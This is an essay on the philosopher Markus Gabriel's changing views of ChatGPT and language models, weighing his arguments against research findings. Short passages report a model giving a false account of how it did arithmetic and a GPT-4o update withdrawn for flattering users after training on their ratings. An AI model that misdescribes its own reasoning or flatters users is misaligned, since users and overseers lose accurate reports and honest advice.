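# Markus Gabriel on ChatGPT and generative AI in the German media

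## Who Markus Gabriel is and why he argued that machines do not think

Markus Gabriel, born in Remagen in 1980, is a German philosopher who writes about artificial intelligence for both colleagues and newspaper readers. He has held the chair in epistemology and modern and contemporary philosophy at the University of Bonn since July 2009, when he was 29. His early scholarly books dealt with Schelling and ancient scepticism. A wider public knows him from the press and from his popular trilogy, *Warum es die Welt nicht gibt* (2013), *Ich ist nicht Gehirn* (2015) and *Der Sinn des Denkens* (2018). Gabriel's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists articles and interviews in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), Der Spiegel, Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Die Welt and the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, along with a weekly column for the FAZ's Sunday paper in 2013. He published an essay on artificial intelligence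 in the university magazine Forschung & Lehre in 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In those years he held that computers do not think, because thinking belongs to living creatures. Since 2025 he has credited AI with insight into human feelings, and in the FAZ he prefers the term "ethical AI" to "ethics of AI" (Gabriel 2026). How compatible the two positions are depends on exactly what he claimed earlier.

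The background to Gabriel's argument is new realism, a position he helped to found. Its best-known thesis is that the world does not exist, where "the world" means a totality containing everything there is. Such a totality would also have to contain itself, which Gabriel regards as a paradox. In his view, things exist in many separate domains, which he calls fields of sense. *Does the world even exist?* (Lüber, 2026) gives the example of a unicorn, which exists in literature and mythology but not in zoology. This bears on machines in two ways. First, if physics describes only one domain among many, a thought can be real without being a physical process. Second, anyone who moves an object from one domain into another without noticing makes a category mistake, and Gabriel suspects that people who talk of conscious robots are doing this.

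### How a language model produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. When a user types a question, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. At each layer, the numbers for one token change depending on the tokens around it, so "bank" ends up with different values beside "river" than beside "loan". The network then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" gets a high probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

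The arithmetic depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the network predicts the next token in passage after passage. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the prediction more accurate. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, on people's ratings of its replies, and on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. Many current models also write out lengthy intermediate steps before they give a final answer.

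Gabriel formed his view before most of this technology reached the public, and he applied it to computers in general. It covers language models because every step just described is data processing.

### The argument of *Der Sinn des Denkens*

The title of Gabriel's (2018) *Der Sinn des Denkens* is a deliberate pun, since *Sinn* can mean a bodily sense as well as meaning or direction. Gabriel intends the first meaning literally and holds that thinking is a sense, on a par with sight, hearing and balance. Just as sight puts a creature in touch with colours and hearing with sounds, thinking puts it in touch with realities that no other sense reaches, such as numbers or justice. A sense here is an interface between a living being and something real, and something is real if one can be wrong about it, as when a person misjudges a proof or mishears a word.

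Gabriel argues that senses in turn need bodies. To see his voodoo doll of Silvio Berlusconi, for example, he needs the doll in front of him, a working brain, and colour receptors that evolution selected over millions of years. He holds that thinking has biological conditions too. On his account, the content of a thought is not material, and he does not identify it with a state of the brain. But nobody can have a thought without being alive and in some bodily state. He calls this view biological externalism, meaning that the words we use to describe thinking refer essentially to something biological.

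Data processing does not meet that condition. Gabriel compares computers to the file folders of a paper bureaucracy, and programs to systems for managing data that people use to solve their problems. He writes that they have no consciousness and therefore do not really think. Here he also assumes that thinking requires consciousness. A reader could agree that a computer feels nothing and still call what it does thinking.

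Gabriel concludes from these premises that a computer can model thinking without thinking, just as a Michelin map can represent France without being France.

Gabriel also says that human intelligence is itself a case of artificial intelligence. People shape how they think through writing, ritual, art and economic life, and over thousands of years they have in this sense produced their own minds. This concedes less to engineers than it seems to, because human intelligence is still the intelligence of an animal. His objection to thinking machines therefore has to rest on their not being alive, since human minds are also made by people.

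### From Ishiguro's android to the Bundeswehr

In 2018 the Japanese broadcaster NHK filmed Gabriel with the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and his Geminoid, a robot built to look like a person. Gabriel asked "Can I touch it?", took the robot's right hand, briefly touched its face and called it an "absent-minded neutral guy". Ishiguro defined a human being as an animal plus technology. Gabriel thought the animal part was what mattered, and saw a danger of dehumanisation in Japan's development of humanoid robots.

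Four years later, the researcher Yue Li asked him in an interview whether the handshake had been a moment of confusion (Li and Gabriel, 2022, *Diverse Cultures, Universal Capacities*). He answered that he owed some respect to Ishiguro's attachment to the object, and that a human organism can hardly help reacting to a human shape, though the reaction should then be corrected by argument. He took the same view of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. It sounds as if someone were talking, he said, but a computer-generated voice is not a voice, just as a chess computer does not play chess. He also called his own claim fallible and said it was not obvious that these systems are mere objects. On a second visit, he said, he would be more accommodating to some of Ishiguro's ideas, though not about what the android is.

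Gabriel expands on the map comparison in the interview. Google Maps shows the distance from Freiburg to Munich, which nobody would learn by walking through the Black Forest, but nobody mistakes the app for the forest. A chess program can likewise detect patterns in Gabriel's game that no human would find. He calls it "an incredibly good model of a chess player" but denies that it is a better player.

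The comparison works better for the forest than for chess. A map contains none of the trees and soil that make up a forest, but a chess program does make the moves that make up a game. Similarly, a computer that simulates addition produces a real sum, though one that simulates rain makes nothing wet. Gabriel acknowledged in passing that one could argue that in the case of AI the map is the territory. The comparison illustrates his view for someone who already thinks of thought as more like rain than like addition, but it gives nobody else a reason to think so.

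Gabriel applied the argument to military ethics in a chapter for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats. The volume containing it, *Bundeswehr der Zukunft* (2023), came out after ChatGPT. The foundation's online presentation, Lammert and Koch's *Bundeswehr of the Future*, is dated 6 July 2023. But Gabriel does not mention ChatGPT, and the newest works he cites are from 2022. He also refers to Ukraine's war of defence, so he probably wrote the text in 2022. The chapter therefore belongs with his earlier position.

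In *Wert und Mensch in der Ethik der KI*, Gabriel defines intelligence as the capacity to solve a given problem in a finite time, and one system is more intelligent than another if it solves the same problem faster. By that measure, AI already beats people at chess, at Go and at finding patterns in large datasets. Yet he denies that the systems are intelligent in themselves. He argues that they take no interest in their own survival and "so far" build no chips or power stations to secure it, and that their solutions serve a purpose only for the people who use them. A few lines later he makes the milder claim that AI systems may be intelligent, but only through their place in a human context. In 2018 he had written without qualification that AI is not intelligent and is dangerous for that reason. His definition of "artificial" has also changed. In the chapter it means "not produced by biological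 reproduction", which excludes human beings.

Gabriel argues that moral understanding depends on our being vulnerable, finite creatures who can feel with one another, so we must avoid delegating our ethics to non-human actors under any circumstances. He grants that machines judge more consistently than people do, but he sees this as a flaw, because a system that consistently applies existing values will block the new insights that change them. He accepts the use of military AI in legitimate defence as long as it stays embedded in the human context.

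### The functionalist objection and the charge of winning by definition

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state results from damage to the body and leads to avoidance and complaint. Anything with the right organisation could be in that state, whatever it is made of. A functionalist can accept that thinking is a sense but deny that a sense needs living tissue.

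Some prominent scientists of consciousness take seriously the possibility that machines could be conscious. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points to Stanislas Dehaene, probably the leading advocate of global workspace theory, which holds that a state is conscious when the brain makes its content available to many processes at once. In 2017 Dehaene and two collaborators argued that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Schwitzgebel himself leaves open whether AI will soon have rich experience or only an empty imitation of it, and he disagrees with people who find the answer obvious.

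Gabriel's fullest reply is his 2021 paper *Could a Robot be Conscious?*, in which he answers the title question "No". He accepts that the physical basis of consciousness varies between species, between individuals and within one individual over time. But he argues that variation among living things does not show that lifeless matter could also be a basis for consciousness. He adds that nobody knows the minimal set of brain processes that goes with consciousness. If consciousness were only a functional role, for all we know a galaxy cluster or a beach might play it.

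The point about variation is sound, and it leaves the question open in both directions. The beach argument is weaker. It works against a functionalist who describes the role so loosely that almost anything could fill it, but one who specifies in detail how information has to be stored, compared and used can easily rule out beaches. Our ignorance of the brain processes also weakens Gabriel's case, because if we do not know what consciousness requires, we do not know that silicon lacks it. For existing machines, he needs only the modest claim that we have no good reason to think them conscious, and others share that view. All About Industries' *Is Artificial Intelligence Already Conscious?* reports that the philosopher Wanja Wiese notes a consensus among experts that current AI systems are not conscious. Wiese also observes, however, that being alive is so strong a requirement that many would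 not find it plausible as a necessary condition for consciousness.

Another objection is that Gabriel rules out machine thinking by defining thinking as something only organisms do. This is fair in places. In the 2022 interval he defined intelligence as the capacity "of an animal" to solve a problem, which excludes machines by definition. The 2021 paper does not include this restriction. It distinguishes "undemanding" intelligence, which is speed at solving a given problem, from "demanding" intelligence, which is the ability to discover an entirely new problem behind an inherited one, and gives arguments that machines lack the demanding kind.

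Gabriel has a better answer for biological externalism itself, taken from the philosophy of language. Aristotle could talk competently about water without knowing that it consists of H2O. His word referred to the stuff in the Aegean, whatever that turned out to be, and he would have been wrong to hold that water could not involve H2O. Gabriel argues that "consciousness" works the same way. People have always used such words for something with a biological basis, so biology is part of what the words refer to, even if no speaker ever included it in a definition. On this view, the claim that machines do not think is a discovery about thinking, and like other discoveries it could prove mistaken.

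This is his strongest answer, but nobody has found out what thinking is in the way that chemists found out what water is. Gabriel writes that we do not know which natural kinds, if any, go with consciousness. Every thinker so far has been alive, but that does not show that life is essential to thinking. People had once seen only animals fly under their own power, and "flying" still turned out to cover aeroplanes. Gabriel's argument requires "thinking" to work like "water" rather than "flying", and the examples of thinkers we have cannot settle whether it does. He is also less categorical than his "No" suggests. He concedes that biological externalism alone would not rule out a robot controlled by lab-grown brain tissue. He thinks such a robot is biologically impossible, but calls that an empirical claim.

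Gabriel's thesis that machines do not think sets no limit on what they can accomplish. In 2018 he wrote that programs outplay people at chess and produce proofs that the best mathematicians struggle to follow. In 2022 he told Li that there "might not be any technological limits to our models", at least for some time, and that superintelligence was already happening, though to the people who use the machines. Even a system that outperformed every human at every task would not refute the thesis, which has the drawback that no performance could count as evidence against it.

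Gabriel does make claims about the limits of machines elsewhere. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung chapter states that nobody can program the practices of forgiveness, debate and compassion, that the subjective perspective of experience will never go into a dataset, and that the capacity for empathy cannot be modelled "as far as we know today". These claims need separate support because they do not follow from the difference between a model and the thing modelled. The claim about empathy concerns only sharing another person's experience, and a system might detect a feeling without sharing it.

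## What he said about ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Gabriel made few documented comments about it over the next two years, and most of them concern AI in general.

Perlentaucher's *Markus Gabriel* lists the items about him in the online magazine's daily digest of the German press. Two date from January 2023. In the Frankfurter Rundschau he told Martin Hesse that the world was not in danger, but that humanity's "morally tolerable" survival was. In Die Zeit he and the art historian Wolfgang Ullrich declared that the autonomy of art was over. Neither summary mentions AI, and the next item dates from 26 January 2026. The digest is selective, so this gap does not show that he was silent for three years. It also has no item from 2022, when he published the book *Der Mensch als Tier* and discussed GPT-3 with Li.

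### The extinction warnings and the call for a pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

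Gabriel came closest to a response in his chapter on the ethics of military AI. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung volume containing it was the subject of an event at the University of Bonn on 21 June 2023, three weeks after the second statement. He had probably finished the text before either statement appeared. Gabriel writes there that AI needs ethical scrutiny for deeper reasons than "Terminator" scenarios. In a footnote he criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* warned that a machine far more capable than humans could escape their control. Gabriel objects that Bostrom describes futuristic systems and neglects the real ones, which already present ethical problems.

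That is an argument about priorities. It gives no reason to think the futuristic systems will never exist, and someone who worries about both kinds of system can accept it. Adding that machines do not think would not help, because a system could do enormous damage without experiencing anything.

Gabriel considers bias the central problem among those he thinks deserve attention now. A weapon trained on prejudiced data might attack members of one group and spare others. He considers the objection that such a weapon would be no worse than a prejudiced soldier. He answers that people have developed ways of correcting their prejudices, such as opposition and the protection of minorities, which no algorithm can carry out. But people can also oppose a biased machine, by auditing it and forcing its owner to change it. His answer is therefore a much stronger argument against leaving the machine unsupervised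 than against using it.

He also says that AI can change society even though it is not social in itself. To be social, a system would have to act on an idea of what others are doing and what it ought to do, and set its own rules in response. AI systems contain only models of this, drawn from data in which people have recorded their ideas about one another. But models of society have social effects, as social networks do, and Gabriel calls this the real reason for an ethics of AI.

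Gabriel argues in the chapter both for restricting AI and for developing it further. He compares AI to nuclear power and says that developing a high-risk technology is defensible only if ethical limits contain its use. He wants highly efficient systems kept away from anyone who ignores the ethics of war. But he also wants the armed forces to optimise their AI so that they do not fall behind in a digital arms race, which would be hard to reconcile with a pause by one side. The chapter does not discuss a moratorium, ChatGPT's effects on schools or civilian jobs, or the AI Act, which the EU institutions were negotiating in 2023.

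### The talk in Munich

In January 2024 Gabriel spoke at DLD, an annual technology conference in Munich. He appeared with René Scheu, who runs an economic policy institute at the University of Lucerne and earlier headed the features section of the Neue Zürcher Zeitung for nearly six years. After a short introduction by Scheu, Gabriel presented what the organisers describe as a new ethical framework for AI.

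According to the organisers' description, Gabriel (2024) argued in *The New Ethics of AI* that AI can change society for the better if its designers make moral progress the goal. AI "may not truly be intelligent like humans", in the organisers' words, but introducing it still disrupts society, so its development needs normative guidance. He proposed that people cooperate in building an AI system to study and improve human moral thinking. He expected such a system to produce new insight into who we are and want to be, and above all into "who we ought to become".

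Gabriel's doubt about the systems' intelligence is consistent with his call for guidance. As in the chapter, the case for an ethics of AI depends on how the systems affect society, and they can affect it whether or not they think.

The proposal is harder to reconcile with what he had published half a year earlier. In the chapter, Gabriel understands moral progress as a gain in moral knowledge. He holds that there are moral facts, meaning true answers to questions about what someone ought to do simply as a human being. For example, anyone who can pull a drowning toddler out of shallow water at no risk to themselves ought to do so, whoever the child is. A system that served moral progress would have to help people discover moral facts they do not yet know.

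But the chapter gives two reasons to doubt that a machine could do this. The first is that training data at best depict the values people already hold, and society still has to argue about whether those values are right. Gabriel says that using such data to teach machines ethics is circular. The second is that new moral insight follows no algorithm. He adds that no general recipe produces it, whether Kant's categorical imperative or the utilitarian's calculation of benefits and harms.

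One can reconcile the two texts by treating the proposed system as an instrument. It might compare many moral judgements and find, say, that people excuse conduct in their own profession that they condemn in others. The people who read the result would then decide which judgement to give up, so the insight would be theirs and they would not have delegated ethics to a machine. On this reading, Gabriel did not change his mind about what machines are between the chapter and the talk. But he did have to weaken the argument about the circle, because data about existing values can evidently contain material for criticising them.

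The word "improve" is more problematic, because improving moral thinking requires a standard for what counts as better. If the developers choose the standard, they have answered the moral question before the system starts work, and if the system chooses it, people have delegated their ethics after all. The organisers' description does not explain how Gabriel would avoid this, beyond the idea that people should build the system cooperatively. According to the headline of Christian Bos's *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“* (2026), a Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger report on a later debate, Gabriel wants to leave moral questions to AI. If that is a fair summary, he was by then proposing much more than an instrument for studying moral thought.

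The Institute for Philosophy and the New Humanities' *Panel Discussion with Daniel Kehlmann and Markus Gabriel* (2024) announced a conversation between Gabriel and the novelist on 1 October, during a week-long seminar on the limits of intelligence. The organisers wanted to question assumptions behind the high value that modern societies put on intelligence as problem-solving. Gabriel had defined intelligence in a similar way in the chapter.

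### Being wrong as the mark of a subject

Gabriel's main scholarly book of the period, *Sense, Nonsense, and Subjectivity* (Harvard University Press, 2024), is about error. Philosophers usually analyse knowledge with the formula "S knows that p", where p is a fact and S is whoever knows it. In the German edition, *Sinn und Unsinn*, Gabriel (2026) complains that they have said a great deal about p and about what "knows" means, but have mostly left out S.

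His thesis about S is that to be a subject is to be wrong about something. In his view, nobody can be right about anything without being wrong about something else, and nobody can ever sort all their true beliefs from their false ones. A person who claims to know something can always be mistaken, although knowledge cannot be, since a mistaken belief would not be knowledge.

Gabriel therefore distinguishes falsity from being wrong. Falsity is a property of sentences, so "Eleven is twelve" is false whether or not anybody believes it, while being wrong is a state that someone is in. He explains this state with an image from Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which a man reaches into a dovecote for a dove and takes out a sparrow, so that he has a bird, but the wrong one. Gabriel concludes that a person who errs has got something partly right, and that the error is a real condition with consequences, sometimes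 for survival.

In the introduction he describes artificial intelligence as only the latest product of our insight into how logically governed, successful thinking works. He does not say there what follows for machines that produce falsehoods. If ChatGPT cites a court ruling that does not exist, the sentence is false, but the distinction suggests that nobody has made an error until a reader believes it, provided ChatGPT is not a subject.

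An argument against thinking machines based on this theory of error would be circular. Many of a language model's mistakes closely resemble the sparrow example, as when the model names a real judge and a real court but attaches them to an invented case. To deny that this is an error, Gabriel has to assume that no one in the machine is trying to refer to anything real, which the theory does not establish. He would have to fall back on biological externalism, which already had difficulties.

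In *Der Irrtum gehört zur Intelligenz*, a blog post about the book, gsohn (2026) applies its ideas to machines at length. According to gsohn, who gives no page or date, Gabriel polemically calls ChatGPT a "bullshit engine". This is the most direct remark about ChatGPT attributed to him in connection with the book. The post also quotes his description of human learning as "socially orchestrated mutual correction", in which others see a thing from a different angle, point out our mistakes and pass on what they have learned to later generations. gsohn contrasts this with a neural network, which adjusts its parameters to meet a target, whereas a person can realise that the target was the wrong one. It is often unclear where Gabriel's view ends and gsohn's begins, but the examples from working life, such as software that ranks job applicants, seem to be gsohn's own.

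### Do language models understand?

Since Harry Frankfurt wrote about "bullshit", philosophers have used the word in a fairly exact sense, to mean speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Applied to ChatGPT, it implies that the system produces plausible sentences with no grasp of what they are about. Unlike the thesis that machines do not think, this is partly a claim about how well ChatGPT performs, so evidence can count against it.

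It is only partly about performance because "understanding" can mean a capacity or an experience. A student with the capacity can add new fractions, spot a mistake and apply the idea to a recipe. The experience is, for example, the moment when a proof that had been a list of lines suddenly makes sense. The two usually occur together in people, so we seldom have to say which we mean, but we do have to when we talk about language models.

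There is good evidence that the models have the capacity in at least some areas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the network with a second one whose parts are easier to interpret, and looked for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a pattern for Texas, then combined it with one for capitals to reach "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model used the intermediate step to reach its answer, and had not merely memorised which words go with "Dallas".

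This kind of evidence is partial, because the method gave the researchers in the same study a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

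A stronger case comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the table has the rows a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. With twenty rows, each is a sum of more than two billion billion terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand steps. The proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, the permanent has no comparable shortcut. In any method of calculating it by addition and multiplication, the number of operations grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

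Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic, so plausible wording is not enough to pass. The systems produced a long chain of correct reasoning that no human had found in more than four decades. Gabriel measures intelligence by speed at solving a given problem, and by that measure they were more intelligent at this task than the mathematicians who had tried it. He could fairly reply that they solved an inherited problem, while the "demanding" intelligence of his 2021 paper consists in discovering new ones. But that reply concedes that the systems have intelligence in the ordinary sense.

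"Bullshit engine" therefore poorly describes what the best models can now do in mathematics. It fits them better when their answers aren't checked, and they still state falsehoods with complete confidence. Understanding is a capacity that both models and people have to different degrees in different subjects.

Neither finding shows whether the models experience anything. The Dallas experiment shows that a pattern representing Texas causes a certain output. Human brains do a great deal of comparable work without experience. For example, a reader settles which meaning of "bank" a sentence requires before noticing that there was a choice. So a concept can have a causal role in a process that nobody experiences. Inferring experience from a causal role requires a theory of which roles are enough, and functionalists and Gabriel disagree about that. Asking the model would not help much either, because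 it confidently gave a mistaken account of how it adds.

The proof is even less informative on this point, because its correctness is a property of the text. Lean would accept the same lines from a conscious mathematician or from a program that felt nothing. Gabriel analyses knowledge as true belief with a non-accidental justification. The theorem is true and the proof justifies it, but it is disputed whether any subject knew the theorem before a human read the proof. Failure to find the proof would have settled just as little, since cats prove no theorems and hardly anyone doubts that they feel pain.

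## From 2025, language models as a mirror of our feelings

### The conversation with Daniel Kehlmann

Gabriel and Kehlmann also talked at phil.cologne, Cologne's international philosophy festival. Das Goetheanum, the weekly magazine of the anthroposophical movement, reported on the conversation in October 2025. According to the event announcement, *My Algorithm and Me*, Kehlmann believes AI puts art particularly at risk, and that we can still do something about it, "but probably not for much longer".

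The moderator, Simone Miller, asked whether AI was the start of a golden age or of a slow displacement of humanity. "It's entirely in our hands," Gabriel answered. He said the outcome depends on which systems we build and especially on who builds them, because AI, unlike other technologies, is not value-neutral. Neural networks form patterns from data, much of which records human behaviour, and reinforce them. Gabriel argued that with AI, behaviour shapes the technology, although people often say that technology changes behaviour. Users supply more data with every query, so they also work for the networks.

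It matters who builds an AI, and not just how people in general behave, because developers choose the texts and instruct the people who rate the answers. Every company can draw on much the same internet, but two companies could start from identical data and train one model to soothe an angry user and another to contradict him. The contrast with other technologies is doubtful, however, because a turnstile too narrow for a wheelchair also reflects its designers' priorities.

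Gabriel called AI systems "simulations of intelligent behavior" and again compared them to a map, remarking that nobody relaxes by pointing at a Mediterranean beach on Google Maps. But this time he suspected that thinking is a different case, and said of the systems, "These things think."

He also set aside an argument from his own chapter on military AI. When Miller brought up adaptation and survival, Gabriel quoted the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn" and called this the "old line of AI philosophy". He now asked whether processing thoughts might already be thinking, even if no living being is doing it. Das Goetheanum links Gottlob Frege to the view that only living beings think, and Hegel to the view that there is thinking in itself. Gabriel left the question open but said it was looking good for Hegel.

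Kehlmann described a model that could communicate in Cornish, although he believed the internet contained little more of the language than a dictionary. He concluded that the data alone cannot explain what AI does. There is more Cornish online than he thought, including an edition of Wikipedia, which weakens his example. Both men denied that AI is conscious but did not want to give a final judgement.

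### From a quarrel about the rubbish to emotional intelligence

Gabriel's focus soon moved from thinking to feelings. The University of Bonn's *Brain and Beyond* (2025) contains his summary of a lecture he was to give on 18 December. In the summary, he calls conversational AI a "magical mirror" and describes an "emotional turn", in which chatbots begin to treat language mainly as a carrier of hidden emotional signals and less as a medium of knowledge and argument.

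The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2026) printed the full argument on 26 January, in an extract from Gabriel's book *Ethische Intelligenz*. He thinks the technology industry treats language as a tool for naming things and exchanging information, which he considers a minor function that other animals' languages share. In his view, human language serves mainly to make our feelings clear to ourselves and to communicate them. Following Wittgenstein, he regards it as the expression of a form of life, and he holds that speakers always reveal more than they realise. He argues that if we recorded everything a person said, muttered and thought in words for even a few hours, we could easily know them better than they know themselves. We would learn from their choice of words, tone, speed, grammatical mistakes and unfinished sentences.

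Gabriel gives the example of a couple quarrelling over who takes out the rubbish. He writes that everyone knows such quarrels are always also about how the two people feel. They may talk only about bins and whose turn it is, but their resentment shows in how they speak.

Language models find patterns in large amounts of language. Gabriel reasons that if language carries our feelings, the models also find patterns in our feelings, including feelings we have not noticed. He concludes that, apart from God or the gods and angels of other religions, AI systems are the only entities known to us that can see through human feelings more deeply and widely than we can.

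The first part of this reasoning is sound, and it does not depend on his view of what language is mainly for. It requires only that text contain traces of feeling, and researchers had evidence years before ChatGPT that a network can detect these. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They did not tell it which reviews were favourable, yet they found a single unit that tracked whether the writer was pleased.

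That result supports the mechanism Gabriel describes but not his dates. In the Gulbenkian Foundation's interview *Subjectivity is as real as the moon and the Lisbon earthquake* (2026), he says that around 2022 AI systems began to detect emotions in language "instead of facts", as an unintended effect of people using them. Radford's network learned about feelings from ordinary text, without any users. Current models also handle both emotions and facts, so emotions did not replace facts.

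The claim that models see more deeply than we do needs further support. A chatbot seldom gets a recording like the one Gabriel imagines. A typed prompt contains only what the user chose to write, without tone or pitch, although voice modes can supply these. It is also hard to check whether a model has found a feeling that the person missed. Suppose one of the quarrelling partners describes the argument to a chatbot, which suggests that she feels unappreciated. She may agree, but the suggestion would fit almost any couple who argue about housework. To show deeper insight, the suggestion would have to be specific to her and later prove right, even though she would have denied it beforehand.

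### The dispute with Ned Block

Gabriel reports that at a workshop in New York in 2025, the American philosopher of mind Ned Block called language models "autocomplete functions on steroids". Gabriel agrees that they started out that way. A phone completes "Herzlichen G" with "Glückwunsch" (congratulations) and not with "Großonkel" (great-uncle), and early language models worked similarly. But he thinks language models do more than this, because our thoughts, feelings, errors and opinions lie behind the patterns they process.

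This does not fully answer Block, because a diary also has its author's feelings behind it but understands nothing. Gabriel has to add that a model uses the emotional pattern when it produces its answer. That is plausible, because a system continuing a quarrel will predict better if it registers that one partner is hurt. Anthropic's experiment with the capital of Texas found a similar intermediate step for geography. Block could accept this too, since "autocomplete" describes the task that developers first set a model and leaves open how complicated the process of performing it must be. If Block meant only that the process involves no experience, Gabriel agrees with him.

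Gabriel has also given a more technical account, which Lüber reported in July 2026. In Gabriel's view, a model processes a book by converting the whole text into a mathematical "space of meaning" rather than going through it line by line. He says the model can find analogies in this space that go beyond the facts, and he thinks this makes it capable of emotional intelligence. His description fits how a model takes in text if the book is short enough to process at once, though the model still writes its answer one token at a time. Such a space could place a sulk about the dishes close to a sulk about money. But the same method also relates chemical formulas to one another, so the space alone does not explain why a model should be good with feelings. That depends on what the model learned from its training texts and how well it applies it.

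### How much the chatbots and their owners learn from us

Gabriel writes that chatbots constantly encourage us to keep talking and offer something new after every answer so that we do not return to our offline lives. Many people ask them for relationship advice, he says, and the advice keeps getting better. In his view, AI is thereby turning from a "system of knowledge" into an "emotional intelligence", while the models and the companies that own them learn ever more precisely how each of us thinks, feels and acts.

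*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and outside economists, measured how common such conversations are. In a large sample of messages from consumer accounts, 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so this small share came to more than 300 million a week. The figures support Gabriel's claim that the practice is widespread, but they do not suggest that it has become the main use of the technology.

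He is less accurate about how the systems learn. He writes that they are dynamic, that every prompt gives them new data and that constant exchange with us makes them better. But a conversation does not change the model's parameters. The model seems to learn during a chat because the software feeds it the earlier messages again with each new one. Some chatbots also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A company may use the chats when it next trains a model, depending on its rules and the user's settings. Models therefore improve when a new version is released, and much of the improvement comes from other sources, such as better training methods and problems with checkable answers.

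Training on users' reactions can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people excessively. The company said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The model had learned what its users like to hear. For example, a person who asks for advice after a quarrel may well prefer a reply that blames their partner.

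Gabriel also confuses knowledge of people in general with knowledge of one person. Training on millions of conversations can teach a model how jealous people usually write, but its information about one user's jealousy comes only from what that user has told it or what the software has stored. He partly acknowledges this when he says that companies that obey data protection law anonymise the chats and cannot trace exactly what an individual entered. Those companies therefore do not learn from the chats how "each individual" feels. His worry is justified where a company keeps a history under a user's name, because people tell chatbots a great deal. *Can AI Scale Ethics?*, Jelinek's essay about Gabriel's recent views, reports his remark that Freud could only have dreamt of hearing such disclosures from his patients.

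He makes a similar leap when he says that no social science is more precise than that of companies like Google and Amazon, which can infer from our searches and purchases what we will want and do next. Success at predicting behaviour is weak evidence of understanding feelings. An online shop can correctly predict that someone will buy a pram without knowing whether she is happy about the baby.

In the Gulbenkian interview, Gabriel says that the systems detect emotional patterns "in order to ultimately manipulate humanity" in the interests of large corporations. He adds that the emotional shift was unintended, and that any way of recognising patterns in reality is positive. These remarks are compatible if he means that companies are exploiting an ability they did not plan. The strength of their motive depends on how they earn money. A company that sells advertising earns more from longer conversations.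 A company that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for the extra computing power, although a user who feels attached is less likely to cancel.

At the end of the extract, Gabriel describes disinformation, breaches of privacy and the manipulation of elections as real dangers against which democracies should protect themselves, but not as the fundamental problem with AI. He thinks the deeper change is that AI has entered parts of human life from which we will never fully remove it, so that we are "no longer alone" in the interior of our souls. This is convincing if "fundamental" means that one problem makes the others worse, since a campaign that knows what a voter fears can manipulate him more easily. But the connection also makes these dangers more important than Gabriel suggests, because rules on who may store and exploit private conversations affect the intimacy that concerns him.

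### Better than all psychotherapists?

Gabriel's boldest claim is that today's AI models "know" us better than all psychotherapists, other counsellors, neuroscientists and social scientists put together. His quotation marks around "know" leave open whether a model knows anything in the way a person does, but the claim still implies that models outperform these experts, which researchers can test.

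Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro did so in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025). They gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five tests that psychologists use to measure how well people understand and manage emotions. Each question describes a situation in words and offers several answers. In one, a colleague has taken the credit for a man's idea, and the best response is to talk to his superior. The models chose the correct answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 56% for people who took the tests in earlier studies. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new questions for each test. When the researchers gave the old and new versions to a total of 467 people, the two versions proved about equally difficult.

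This is good evidence that language models know a lot about emotions, and developers have since released much stronger models. But the human average did not come from psychotherapists. The questions also describe invented people and state the relevant facts, while a therapist has to find out what is wrong with a real person who may be hiding it.

Hatch and colleagues compared ChatGPT with therapists in *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025). They collected replies from 13 therapists and from ChatGPT to 18 short descriptions of problems in couples therapy. The 830 participants could barely tell which replies came from ChatGPT, and on average they rated its replies higher on qualities such as empathy and cultural competence. That supports Gabriel's observation that people find the advice good. However, the participants judged single written replies, and ChatGPT's were longer. The study did not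 follow any couples to see whether they got on better afterwards.

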